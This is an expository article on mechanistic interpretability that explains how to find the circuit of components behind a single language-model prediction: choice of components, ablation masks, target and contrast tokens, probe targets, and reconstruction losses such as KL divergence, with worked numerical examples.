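# Objectives for discovering circuits that explain a specific model prediction

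## What it means to find the circuit behind one prediction

A circuit is a small set of a neural network's internal parts that researchers think is responsible for some piece of the network's behavior. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to work out what the parts of a trained network compute. Most published circuits explain a type of behavior, such as adding two numbers, but a circuit can also explain a single prediction, such as a language model giving a high probability to "her" as the next word after "The princess lost". Finding the circuit behind that prediction means identifying the parts of the model that produced it and showing that the model still makes the prediction without the other parts.

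### From a prompt to next-token probabilities

Circuit research on language models deals almost entirely with transformers, the design behind most current systems. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added.

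Each layer adds to the residual stream in two ways. First come the attention heads, which work in parallel. A head at position i compares that position with itself and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of what it finds there. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use:

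head output at position i = Σ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W, summed over all positions j ≤ i

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, and the matrix W determines what information the head copies. Information moves between positions only through heads. The second addition comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much circuit research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block.

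After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one raw score z for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)), summed over all tokens w

The model predicts the next token at every position, so a single run on the example prompt yields a prediction after "When", another after "When Mary", and so on up to the final "to". Explaining one of these predictions requires choosing a target position, where the model makes the prediction, and a target token, whose score or probability at that position is to be explained. Tokens after the target position don't affect the prediction, because attention heads attend only to the current and earlier positions.

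Because heads and MLP blocks all add to the same stream, the logits also split into a sum, with one term for each head, each MLP block and the embedding. (A normalization step before the final matrix rescales the total, so the split is exact only if that scale is treated as fixed.) Each head's term gives the amount it directly adds to the score of "Mary", but these terms don't capture a head's indirect effects. An early head may add nothing to that score and still determine which name a later head copies. Researchers therefore have to intervene on the model to find the circuit.

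### What can serve as a component

A component, in what follows, is any internal part that a method can keep or remove. Six kinds are in use:

- an attention head, which moves information between positions;
- an MLP block, the whole of a layer's position-by-position processing;
- a neuron, one of the numbers inside an MLP block;
- a learned feature, a pattern of activity that a second network, trained for the purpose, extracts from the model;
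- a parameter subcomponent, a rank-one piece of a weight matrix, the unit that Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, adopt;
- an edge, the path by which the output of one part enters the input of a later one.

The choice of unit changes the size of the problem by orders of magnitude. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has only 144 heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines models with 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks combined, and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons. Some studies treat the same head at two positions as two components, which multiplies the count again.

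Smaller parts can separate computations that a whole MLP block lumps together. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that single neurons are workable units despite their number. Learned features tend to be easier to put into words, but Wu and Barez point out that the second network that learns them often fails to reproduce the model's activity accurately, so a circuit made of these features may describe that network better than the model.

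### Masks, ablation and the general objective

Once the components are fixed, a circuit amounts to a list of which ones to keep. The usual way to write the list is a mask, a number m between 0 and 1 for each component, where 1 means kept and 0 means removed. Removal means ablation: the researcher replaces the component's activity with zero, with an average, or with the value it takes on another input. That other input is often a counterfactual prompt, an altered version of the original that changes the fact on which the prediction depends, for instance by swapping the names. A mask between the two extremes blends the two activities:

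activity used = m × original activity + (1 − m) × replacement activity

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, apply this formula to edges. The blend lets them adjust thousands of masks by gradient descent before rounding each one to 0 or 1.

A circuit's output is the output of the full model with everything outside the circuit ablated, so it depends on the replacement values as well as on the parts kept. The circuit therefore can't be extracted and run as a small standalone program. Changing the ablation method can even reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods, a finding that Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) cite in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* as a reason to distrust any single score.

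Replacement also works in two directions, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares. In "noising", the researcher runs the original prompt but inserts a component's activity from the counterfactual prompt. If performance drops, the component was necessary. In "denoising", the researcher runs the counterfactual prompt but inserts the component's activity from the original prompt. If performance recovers, the component was sufficient. The two tests can give different results for the same component.

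The search for a good mask then has a general form:

total loss = reconstruction loss + λ × sparsity penalty

The reconstruction loss measures how badly the circuit reproduces the chosen output. One common version is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the circuit's probabilities lie from the full model's. The sparsity penalty grows with each component kept, and λ sets its weight. If the penalty is a plain count, every component in the best circuit must lower the reconstruction loss by at least λ, because otherwise dropping it would reduce the total. Bhaskar and colleagues state the same trade-off as a constraint, minimizing the divergence among circuits that leave out at least a given fraction of the edges. They average the divergence over many prompts for a task, but this average reduces to a single term for one prediction.

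No one can try every mask. The heads of GPT-2 small alone allow 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, about 2 × 10⁴³, so every practical method approximates.

### Indirect object identification and the three aims

The best-known circuit concerns sentences like the one about Mary and John. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named the task indirect object identification. The prompt mentions two people, repeats one of them as the giver, and stops where the receiver's name should come. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured success as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, so the giver's name is a contrast token, an alternative to compare with the target token. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

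The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups, and its main path has three stages. "Duplicate token heads" detect that "John" occurs twice. "S-inhibition heads" pass this information to the last position, where it reduces attention to "John". "Name mover heads" then attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues formulated three criteria for judging the resulting circuit, which later work has largely kept. In what follows, F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, F(C) is the circuit's, and C − K is the circuit with a set of components K also removed.

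A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the model, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small. Here the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Many later papers instead use a normalized score, which is 1 for a circuit that matches the model and 0 for one that does no better than the model with everything ablated.

A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary components. For each component, there should be some set K of other components such that removing the component after removing K clearly changes the logit difference. All 26 heads passed this test, though for some the change was as small as 1% of the original logit difference.

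A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses. The test is to remove the same set of components K from both the circuit C and the model M, and |F(C − K) − F(M − K)| should be small for every K taken from the circuit. Wang and colleagues explain the need for completeness with a model that has two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. One of them alone is perfectly faithful but is only half of the explanation, since the model can still answer correctly without it by using the other.

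GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, but a greedy search still found sets K for which the completeness gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was clearly less complete, yet its faithfulness gap of 0.1 was smaller than the full circuit's, so choosing between the two by faithfulness alone would have led to the worse explanation.

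The general objective also fails to reward completeness, since its two terms stand only for faithfulness and minimality. The penalty even discourages completeness, because when two circuits are interchangeable, the mask with the lowest total loss keeps one and discards the other. Scoring components one at a time has problems too. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that this ranks the backup heads above the primary ones, with effects of 0.74 and 0.14 respectively. They also report necessity, the share of the behavior that disappears when they ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model intact. This is the completeness test with K set to the whole circuit, and it takes far less computation than searching through all the subsets.

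### Task circuits and single-prompt circuits

The circuit of Wang and colleagues is a task circuit, meant to explain one kind of behavior across a dataset of similar prompts. A single-prompt circuit is meant to explain the model's output on one input. Wu and Barez call these "capability circuits" and "query circuits", and liken the first to a global explanation of a skill and the second to a local explanation of an answer. Someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular reply to a particular user needs a single-prompt circuit.

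A task circuit may not explain a single prediction, because the standard procedure scores every component on every prompt and then averages the scores. If an edge has an effect of 1.0 on five prompts out of a hundred and none on the others, its average is 0.05, so it ranks below an edge with an effect of 0.1 on all of them. A circuit built from the top-ranked edges can therefore leave out the edge that matters most for those five prompts. Averaging helps with noise by diluting accidental high scores from single prompts, but it also dilutes the scores of mechanisms that only a few prompts use.

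Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed that averaging over a dataset can hide differences between the circuits used for different inputs. They mixed two unrelated tasks in equal parts, addition and recalling which object is in which box, and looked for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its normalized score was 0.92 for addition and 0.70 for the boxes, as good as or better than the circuits found on each task separately. Those separate circuits were nearly useless on each other's task, scoring −0.17 and 0.12. The mixed circuit was mostly a union of the two, but this could not be seen from its high faithfulness.

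Circuits can also differ within what looks like one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants, which differed in wording, complexity or subject matter, and found that the circuits carried over in both directions for only 43. For 86 pairs they carried over in one direction, which may only mean that one mechanism includes the other. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced indirect object identification prompt by prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters according to which name came first, and one name mover head received markedly different input signals in the two clusters. A list of heads averaged over both name orders would include that head but would not show that its inputs differ.

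How well an average over prompts describes each one also depends on the kind of component. Li and Subramani built a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task and combined the components that appeared in at least half of the circuits. This shared set covered a median of 88.6% of each prompt's own circuit for heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9% for neurons. Noise in the neuron scores may explain some of that gap, but a shared set of neurons is clearly a poor description of any one prompt's circuit.

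### How the methods developed

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand in 2022, working backward from the logits one group of heads at a time. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with ACDC, an algorithm that tests edges one by one and discards those with little effect. They also adapted a 2021 masking method for comparison. In 2024 Bhaskar and colleagues made learned masks practical for edges and applied them to a model with 13 billion parameters. In 2025 and 2026, researchers turned to single prompts. Some traced learned features through a substitute network, while Wu and Barez worked within the original model, as did Franco and colleagues. Braun and colleagues searched the model's weights rather than its activity.

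### The decisions to make

Conmy and colleagues describe circuit research as three steps: choose a behavior with a dataset and a metric, choose the units, and intervene until only the necessary parts are left. For a single prediction these steps break up into smaller decisions, each of which can change the circuit that comes out:

1. what kind of component to keep or remove;
2. which prompt, target position and target token to explain, and whether to compare the target with a contrast token;
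3. which reconstruction loss the circuit must keep low;
4. which sparsity penalty to charge, and how large to make λ;
5. what to put in place of the removed components;
6. how to search for the mask, by scoring components or by learning all the masks together;
7. how to test whether the circuit reproduces the prediction, whether the model really relies on it, and whether it survives a change of wording, data or random seed.

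## Choosing the prompt, the position and the target token

Before computing any loss, a researcher has to choose a prompt, a target position and a target token. These choices determine what the circuit has to explain. For the prompt "The princess lost", one circuit may explain why the model prefers "her" to "his" and another why it prefers "her" to "the", and both can be accurate.

### Ending the prompt at the decision

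The prompt has to stop just before the token that reveals the behavior. The sentence about Mary and John does this naturally, but other sentences need extra words. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) studies gender bias with sentences like "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them". The model's next-token predictions within that sentence don't show who it takes "she" to be, so the paper appends "The pronoun she refers to the", after which the model should name a profession. The added words are part of the input, so the resulting circuit may differ from the one the model uses on "she" in running text. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines models that maintain a store of remembered facts. Its prompts end partway through a structured record, at an "event" field where the next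 token is ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE.

Settings that change the preceding text can also change which tokens need explaining. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared runs with and without step-by-step reasoning on 21 failures of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. In four cases, the tokens to explain were different because the model had reached its error in a different way.

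Researchers usually filter prompts by whether the model answers correctly. Mao and colleagues trace only correct cases, so their circuits can't explain the model's mistakes. To study gender bias, Haklay and colleagues instead keep only the prompts on which Llama-3-8B picks the stereotyped profession over the correct one. This happened on 64.8% of the doctor-and-nurse prompts.

### One target position or all of them

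The reconstruction loss can cover the model's predictions at all positions or at only one. The sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens, and few of the 14 predictions have anything to do with who receives the drink, but a loss over all positions requires the circuit to reproduce all of them. A circuit that does this also reproduces the last prediction, so the smallest circuit for the last position can't be larger than the smallest circuit for all positions, and it is likely much smaller.

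Work by Braun and colleagues at Goodfire suggests why. They measure causal importance, a value from 0 to 1 for how much their method protects a parameter subcomponent from ablation on a given input and position. In one layer of their small language model, two subcomponents that together direct attention to recent tokens are causally important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. One that responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common words is causally important on only 16%. Another responds to most forms of "to be" but usually matters only after words such as "it" or "there". If the loss covers every position in a long text, the circuit has to keep all of these, since each matters somewhere. A single prediction may need the first two and only a few of the specialized ones. These figures support the direction of the difference but not its size, because they don't measure circuit size.

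### Shared and per-position masks

Even when the objective scores only one position, the mask has to cover earlier positions too, because components there can affect the prediction. In indirect object identification, the duplicate token heads act at the second "John", four tokens before the end, and other heads then move the result to later positions. A researcher can rule out in advance only the last layer's components at earlier positions, because no later head can move their output to the target position.

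One mask can cover all positions, so that a head is in the circuit at every position or at none, or each position can have its own mask. With separate masks, the 144 heads of GPT-2 small become 2,016 components on a 14-token prompt. The number of edges grows even more, because attention also creates edges between positions. Haklay and colleagues count about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small on an average prompt for this task, about 18 times as many as without separating positions, and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B.

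Using separate masks for each position avoids two errors that arise from adding up an edge's scores over positions. First, an edge that scores +10 at "Mary" and −10 at the second "John" has a total of zero, so the method discards it although it matters at both positions. Second, an edge that scores 1 at all 14 positions outranks an edge that scores 10 at a single position. Averaging over prompts causes this second error too.

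Haklay and colleagues measured both errors on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. To measure cancellation, they ranked edges by sums of absolute scores and by sums that let opposite signs at different positions cancel. The two rankings disagreed on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. To measure the second error, they compared ranking edges by their summed scores with ranking them by their largest score at any one position, and 17.5% of the top 1% changed. When they applied a single rule to different subsets of the data, the rankings differed by only 3.9% and 3.6%, so sampling noise explains little of these disagreements.

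The position-aware method scores each edge separately at each position. A head computes its output from a query vector at its own position and from key and value vectors at that position and earlier ones. To score an edge between positions, the method replaces one of these vectors with its value from the counterfactual prompt, recomputes the head's output and estimates the effect on the target. The tests covered indirect object identification, gender bias and a "greater-than" task, in which GPT-2 small must continue "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness, measured by how often their top token matched the full model's, at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignore position. On the greater-than task, they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges for similar faithfulness.

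For a task circuit, per-position masks are hard to align across prompts because the fifth token may play different roles in different prompts. Haklay and colleagues handle this with a schema, a list of named spans such as "subject", which covers "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another. They add up scores within each span and average them over prompts. The choice of spans affects the result. When a language model wrote the greater-than schema unaided, it put all four digits of the starting year in one span, and the resulting smaller circuits were less faithful than those from schemas that separated the century from the last two digits.

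A single-prompt circuit needs no schema because there are no other prompts to align, so per-position masks are the natural choice for explaining one prediction. The remaining drawback is that optimizing thousands or even millions of masks on one prompt makes it more likely that some components fit by accident.

### Which token to explain

If the model is confident and right, its top token is also the correct token. Otherwise, the researcher has to choose between several targets.

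Choosing the model's top token as the target helps explain why the model wrote what it did, but that token may not reflect the behavior of interest. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contradictory instructions, such as to write at least ten sentences and to write fewer than five, and traced the first token of its reply. But a reply can begin with the same word whichever instruction the model follows. In about three quarters of the prompts where a system instruction conflicted with a user's, both instructions pushed the first token's logit in the same direction. We would expect this if that token often had little to do with the conflict.

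On ordinary text, the top token is often a default such as a newline or punctuation mark. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) sampled sentences from the Pile, a large text collection, and found that newlines and punctuation made up two thirds of GPT-2 small's top tokens. These tokens become more likely as the model loses context, so a nearly empty circuit could reproduce them well. Chen and colleagues therefore kept only sentences whose top token was a word with a probability of at least 0.1.

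When the model is wrong, tracing the correct token shows what supported the right answer, while tracing the token the model chose shows what produced the error. Tracing a token the model rejected can also be informative. Chen and colleagues traced the score of the repeated name, "John" in the example, relative to the right answer. The first mention of the name received 22.2% of all positive credit and the second only 7.3%. In control prompts without a repeated name, a name in the second mention's position received 23.9% for predicting itself. The second "John" therefore does little to make the model repeat the name, which fits the suppression Wang and colleagues had found.

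A target can also combine several tokens. Mao and colleagues use up to five of the model's top tokens, enough to cover at least 80% of the probability. Combining tokens makes sense when the probability is spread over near-synonyms. But if the set contains both "her" and "the", the circuit will mix the reasons for predicting each. Grouping tokens by meaning avoids this. The greater-than task has many right answers, so Haklay and colleagues use the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones.

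### Why a raw logit is a poor target

The simplest target would be the logit of the target token on its own. However, adding the same constant c to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels in the softmax:

exp(z(v) + c) / Σ exp(z(w) + c) = exp(c) exp(z(v)) / (exp(c) Σ exp(z(w))) = p(v)

Take a vocabulary of just three tokens:

| | z("her") | z("his") | z("the") | p("her") | "her" minus mean | "her" minus "his" |
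|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 added to each | 12 | 11 | 10 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 5 and 5 subtracted | −2 | −4 | −5 | 0.84 | 1.67 | 2 |

In the second row, the raw logit of "her" rises by 10 but the prediction doesn't change. In the third row, it falls by 4, but the probability of "her" rises because the other two logits fall further. A method that explains the raw logit would count a component that caused the second row's change as promoting "her" and one that caused the third row's change as suppressing it.

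Two repairs are common, and the last two columns show that both work. The first subtracts the mean logit over the whole vocabulary, to explain why the model favors the target token over an average token. The second subtracts the logit of a contrast token, to explain why the model favors the target over that alternative. Both also apply to individual components. A component's direct contribution to a logit is the product of its output and that token's vector in the final matrix, so one subtracts the average vector, or the contrast token's vector, from the target's before multiplying.

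Chen and colleagues show how much this can matter in GPT-2, whose raw logits for the target are around −100. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the target number among the input tokens so that the shares add up to it. To check the shares, they deleted tokens from most to least relevant and, in a separate run, from least to most relevant. If the ranking is good, the target's probability should fall faster in the first case. With the raw logit, the shares had a negative sum on 99.5% of examples, and the ranking passed the check on only 6%, where a random ranking would pass on about half. The method had in effect attributed the offset of −100 to the tokens, which reversed the ranking. With the mean subtracted, the same method passed on 99% of sentences.

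This problem affects circuit searches based on ablation less, because they measure changes in the target logit and a fixed offset cancels. But an ablation can itself shift all the logits together, and that shift doesn't cancel. The problem also affects Zeng's analysis, which divides the top token's raw logit between the two instructions. Subtracting the mean logit could change the size and even the sign of those shares.

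One weakness of a logit difference is that it ignores all tokens except the two it compares. If a circuit gives "her" a logit of 2, "his" 1 and "the" 5, it preserves the original difference between "her" and "his", but the probability of "her" drops from 0.67 to 0.05. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the loss.

### What the contrast token determines

"Her" and "his" are both possessive pronouns, so contrasting them removes whatever makes the model expect a possessive and leaves what it knows about the princess's gender. "Her" and "the" differ in grammar, since one is a pronoun and the other an article. But this contrast doesn't isolate grammar, because a component that favors "her" for reasons of gender also raises it above "the". Suppose that one component carries only gender and another only grammar:

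| Contribution to | "her" | "his" | "the" | "her" − "his" | "her" − "the" | mean of "her" and "his" − "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender component | +2 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Grammar component | +3 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Contrasting "her" with "his" finds only the gender component, while using "the" as the contrast also brings in the grammar component. To isolate grammar, one has to average the two pronouns and then subtract "the". Chen and colleagues use a similar target for the greater-than task, the average over valid years minus the average over invalid ones. Real components won't separate so neatly, but the same arithmetic applies to any model, so two researchers who explain "her" on the same prompt can get different circuits by choosing different contrasts, without either making a mistake.

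### Finding a contrast token when the model errs

In the princess example, the alternatives are obvious. When a long answer goes wrong, the researcher has to find where it does so and then decide what the model should have written there. Tan and colleagues published a procedure for this and applied it to 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), GAIA2 (multi-step tasks for agents), MATH and EvalPlus (programming).

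1. The target token is the first token at which the answer departs from a correct course. Four language models each propose one, and human annotators check the cases on which at least two agree.
2. The contrast token comes from the model's ten most likely tokens at that position. It is the highest-ranked one that would put the answer back on a correct course if it replaced the target.
3. If none of the ten qualifies, the researchers look at the top ten of a stronger model from the same family, and failing that choose a suitable token by hand.
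4. The target's logit must exceed the contrast token's by more than 1, which means that the model considers it at least 2.7 times as likely. Differences in numerical precision alone can shift logit differences by about 0.5.

The first step was fairly reliable. On the three benchmarks for which Tan and colleagues report agreement, at least two models placed the error within three tokens of each other in 87% to 89% of cases. The second step eliminated many more failures, leaving a usable pair for 20.8% of them on IFEval, 17.0% on GAIA2, 40.7% on MATH and 19.6% on EvalPlus. On IFEval and GAIA2, about two thirds of all failures were excluded because no single token would have corrected the answer. The procedure thus selects for mistakes that depend on one token and mostly excludes those that build up over several steps.

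For the remaining cases, Tan and colleagues used relevance propagation to divide the logit difference among the input tokens. This was enough to explain most failures on every benchmark except MATH. In one IFEval case, the user had forbidden commas, but Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma where " and" would have been fine. The word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against the comma, whereas in the larger Qwen3-4B it clearly did. Giving too little weight to relevant words was the most common pattern overall. On MATH, many errors stayed unexplained even after the researchers traced relevance through the layers, since knowing which words led to an error reveals little about the arithmetic behind it. In one such error, the model continued "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4" with 0 instead of 1.

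Annotators judged whether each failure counted as explained. They at first agreed on only 47% to 71% of cases, and reached 88% agreement on one benchmark after discussing their definitions. A masking test supports the method more firmly because it doesn't depend on such judgments. In all 60 failures tested, masking the most relevant input tokens (1.7 on average) turned the model away from its error.

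The choice of contrast token made a moderate difference. Tan and colleagues tried three other contrast tokens for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten most important input tokens stayed the same. The sample is small and the result covers only input tokens. Internal components could well be more sensitive, since the gender component above disappears under one contrast and dominates under another.

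### Tokenization traps

A model predicts tokens, which don't always match the words or numbers a researcher has in mind. On the greater-than task, GPT-2 small gets 100% of the prompts right, while Llama-3-8B, a far larger model, gets 0%. Haklay and colleagues trace this to the way Llama splits a four-digit year into a token of three digits and a token of one. The prompt ends in a two-digit token, "17", and Llama has presumably never been trained on one followed by another two digits, so it produces blank space instead. A circuit for the "correct" token on this prompt would explain a number that Llama doesn't predict. GPT-2's tokenizer doesn't split all years the same way either, and Chen and colleagues had to exclude the years it stores as a single token.

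Most tokenizers treat "her" with a space before it and "her" without one as two different tokens, and only the first is a plausible continuation of "The princess lost". If the answer is longer than one token, the target covers only its first token. If the target word and the contrast word begin with the same token, their logit difference at that position is zero by definition. For this reason, Haklay and colleagues use only professions that are a single token. Printing the prompt as a list of tokens, together with the model's most likely next tokens, helps catch these problems before starting a search.

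### Probe scores as targets

All of these targets are things the model might write. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) argues that such targets miss anything a model represents but doesn't express. Its example is a report that quotes a toxic message in a neutral tone. The model may continue with the harmless word "removed", and a circuit for "removed" need not include the parts that detected the quote's toxicity.

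They propose to explain the score of a linear probe instead. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept in the model's internal activity. To build one for toxicity, they average the residual stream at the last token over toxic texts and over harmless texts, then use the difference between the two averages as a direction θ. The score for a new prompt is the product θ · x, where x is the residual stream at the chosen position and layer. Because this score is a single number, it can replace the logit in the search. The researcher still has to choose a position, and now also a layer. Palit and colleagues choose the layer at which the average score of positive examples rises most steeply, because later layers may simply carry the information along.

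They then built two circuits of learned features for each prompt, one for the probe score and one for the next token, and ablated the features that appeared in only one of them. In Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, this gave:

| Concept | Original score | Score without probe-only features | Next token changed | Score without token-only features | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
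| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% | 101.8 | 100% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 | 0% | 28.7 | 100% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% | 41.8 | 100% |

A fourth concept, reasoning, followed the same pattern, with the second ablation changing 92% of next tokens. Palit and colleagues conclude from this that representing a concept and producing a token depend on separate circuits. The results show that a circuit for the next token can leave out features that matter a great deal for the probe, but full separation is harder to defend. A feature counts as probe-only because it was not in the token circuit, so its small effect on the token is partly due to selection. The token-only sets were also 1.8 to 4.2 times as large as the probe-only sets. Most importantly, the features common to both circuits had strong effects on both outcomes. Ablating them lowered the toxicity score to 36.5 and changed 38%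 of next tokens, and for truthfulness it lowered the score to 2.9 and changed 67%.

A probe target is also less useful if the probe is inaccurate. In Gemma-2-2B the four probes classified 80% to 90% of new examples correctly, but in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B the truthfulness probe was correct on only 55%, barely better than guessing, and removing its features had no measurable effect on the score. Even an accurate probe may track something other than the concept it is named after. The most informative feature for sentiment fired almost equally on positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to detect that the text is a review. One of the main features for truthfulness responds to place names, which are common in the false statements of the training data. A circuit for a probe score explains why the probe can read information from the model's activity, but another experiment is needed to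 show that the model uses that information for its prediction.

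## Choosing the loss that the circuit must keep low

After choosing a target, the researcher has to decide what counts as reproducing it. A circuit that explains the prediction "her" after "The princess lost" might have to make "her" as likely as possible, keep it more likely than "his", or give every token the same probability as the full model. Each requirement needs a different reconstruction loss.

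### The losses in use

In the formulas below, p(v) is the full model's probability for token v at the target position, and q(v) is the circuit's. The circuit's logit for the target token t minus its logit for the contrast token c is d. The two differences carry a minus sign so that lower is better in every row.

| Loss | Formula | What it rewards | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the target | −log q(t) | A high probability for the target | The full model's output, and how the remaining probability is spread |
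| Cross-entropy over two candidates | −log [q(t) / (q(t) + q(c))] | A high share for the target within the pair | The full model's output, and all tokens outside the pair |
| KL divergence | Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)], summed over all tokens | The same probabilities as the full model | Whether the prediction is correct |
| Logit difference | −d | A large lead over the contrast token | The full model's output, and all tokens outside the pair |
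| Probability difference | −[total q of right answers − total q of wrong ones] | More probability on right answers than on wrong ones | The full model's output, and which of the right answers is likely |
| KL with a margin | KL + max(0, m − d) | The full model's probabilities, and a lead of at least m | Any lead beyond m, except through the KL term |

Cross-entropy over two candidates equals log(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the logit difference, so increasing d has diminishing returns. Raising d from 0 to 1 lowers the cross-entropy by 0.38, but raising d from 5 to 6 lowers it by only 0.004. The plain logit difference counts both steps equally, so a search that uses it can keep improving its score by increasing d long after the target candidate is well ahead.

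The probability difference suits tasks with several right answers. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) uses it for subject-verb agreement, where a prompt such as "The book on the table" should make singular verbs more likely than plural ones. The paper uses the logit difference when there is one right token and one wrong one. The logit difference can also compare groups of tokens by summing the logits in each group, but a constant added to every logit then cancels only if the groups are the same size. Averaging the logits within each group removes this restriction.

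The three-token vocabulary from the previous section shows what each loss misses. The full model has logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "her", "his" and "the". Circuit A is the one from that section with the logit of "the" raised to 5, and circuit B swaps the logits of "his" and "the". The last two columns give the differences without the minus sign.

| | q("her") | q("his") | q("the") | Cross-entropy on "her" | Cross-entropy, "her" or "his" | KL | Logit difference | Probability difference |
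|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Circuit A | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 3.07 | 0.31 | 2.21 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Circuit B | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.58 |

Like the logit difference, the two-candidate cross-entropy does not reflect the rise of "the" in circuit A. Circuit B leaves the cross-entropy on "her" unchanged and scores better than the model in the three columns that compare "her" with "his". Only KL penalizes the swap, because it is the only one of these losses that is lowest when the circuit matches the model.

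### Getting the answer right and behaving like the model

A later section examines a circuit for "The princess lost" that gives the target a probability of 0.895, while the full model gives it 0.586. The cross-entropy on the target is −log 0.895 = 0.111 nats for the circuit and −log 0.586 = 0.534 nats for the model (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). The circuit therefore scores better on this loss than the model it is supposed to explain.

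KL treats the same change as an error. The two target probabilities aren't enough to calculate it exactly, but they give a minimum if we treat all other tokens as one class, with a probability of 0.414 in the model and 0.105 in the circuit:

0.586 × log(0.586 / 0.895) + 0.414 × log(0.414 / 0.105) = −0.248 + 0.568 = 0.320 nats

This is a lower bound because the full KL splits into two parts:

KL = two-class KL + (1 − p(t)) × KL among the other tokens

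The last factor compares how the model and the circuit divide the remaining probability, after rescaling each to sum to one. It is never negative, and is zero only if the circuit scales the probabilities of all the other tokens by the same factor. For example, the model's remaining 0.414 might consist of 0.300 for "the" and 0.114 for "his". If the circuit gives them 0.076 and 0.029, the proportions are the same and KL stays at 0.32. If it gives them 0.020 and 0.085, KL rises to 0.60, while the cross-entropy on "her" is still 0.111.

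If the search continued, the two losses would also favor opposite changes to the circuit's logit for "her". *MASS* (2026), a paper on training one set of predictions to imitate another, derives q(v) − p(v) as the slope of KL with respect to the circuit's logit for token v. For "her" this is 0.895 − 0.586 = 0.309, so KL falls if the logit goes down. The same formula with p("her") set to 1 gives the slope of cross-entropy on the target, which is −0.105, so cross-entropy falls if the logit goes up. A search can therefore lower cross-entropy by dropping components that hold "her" back, such as any that favor "the". Those components are needed to explain why the model gives "her" 59% and not 90%, though not to explain what supports "her".

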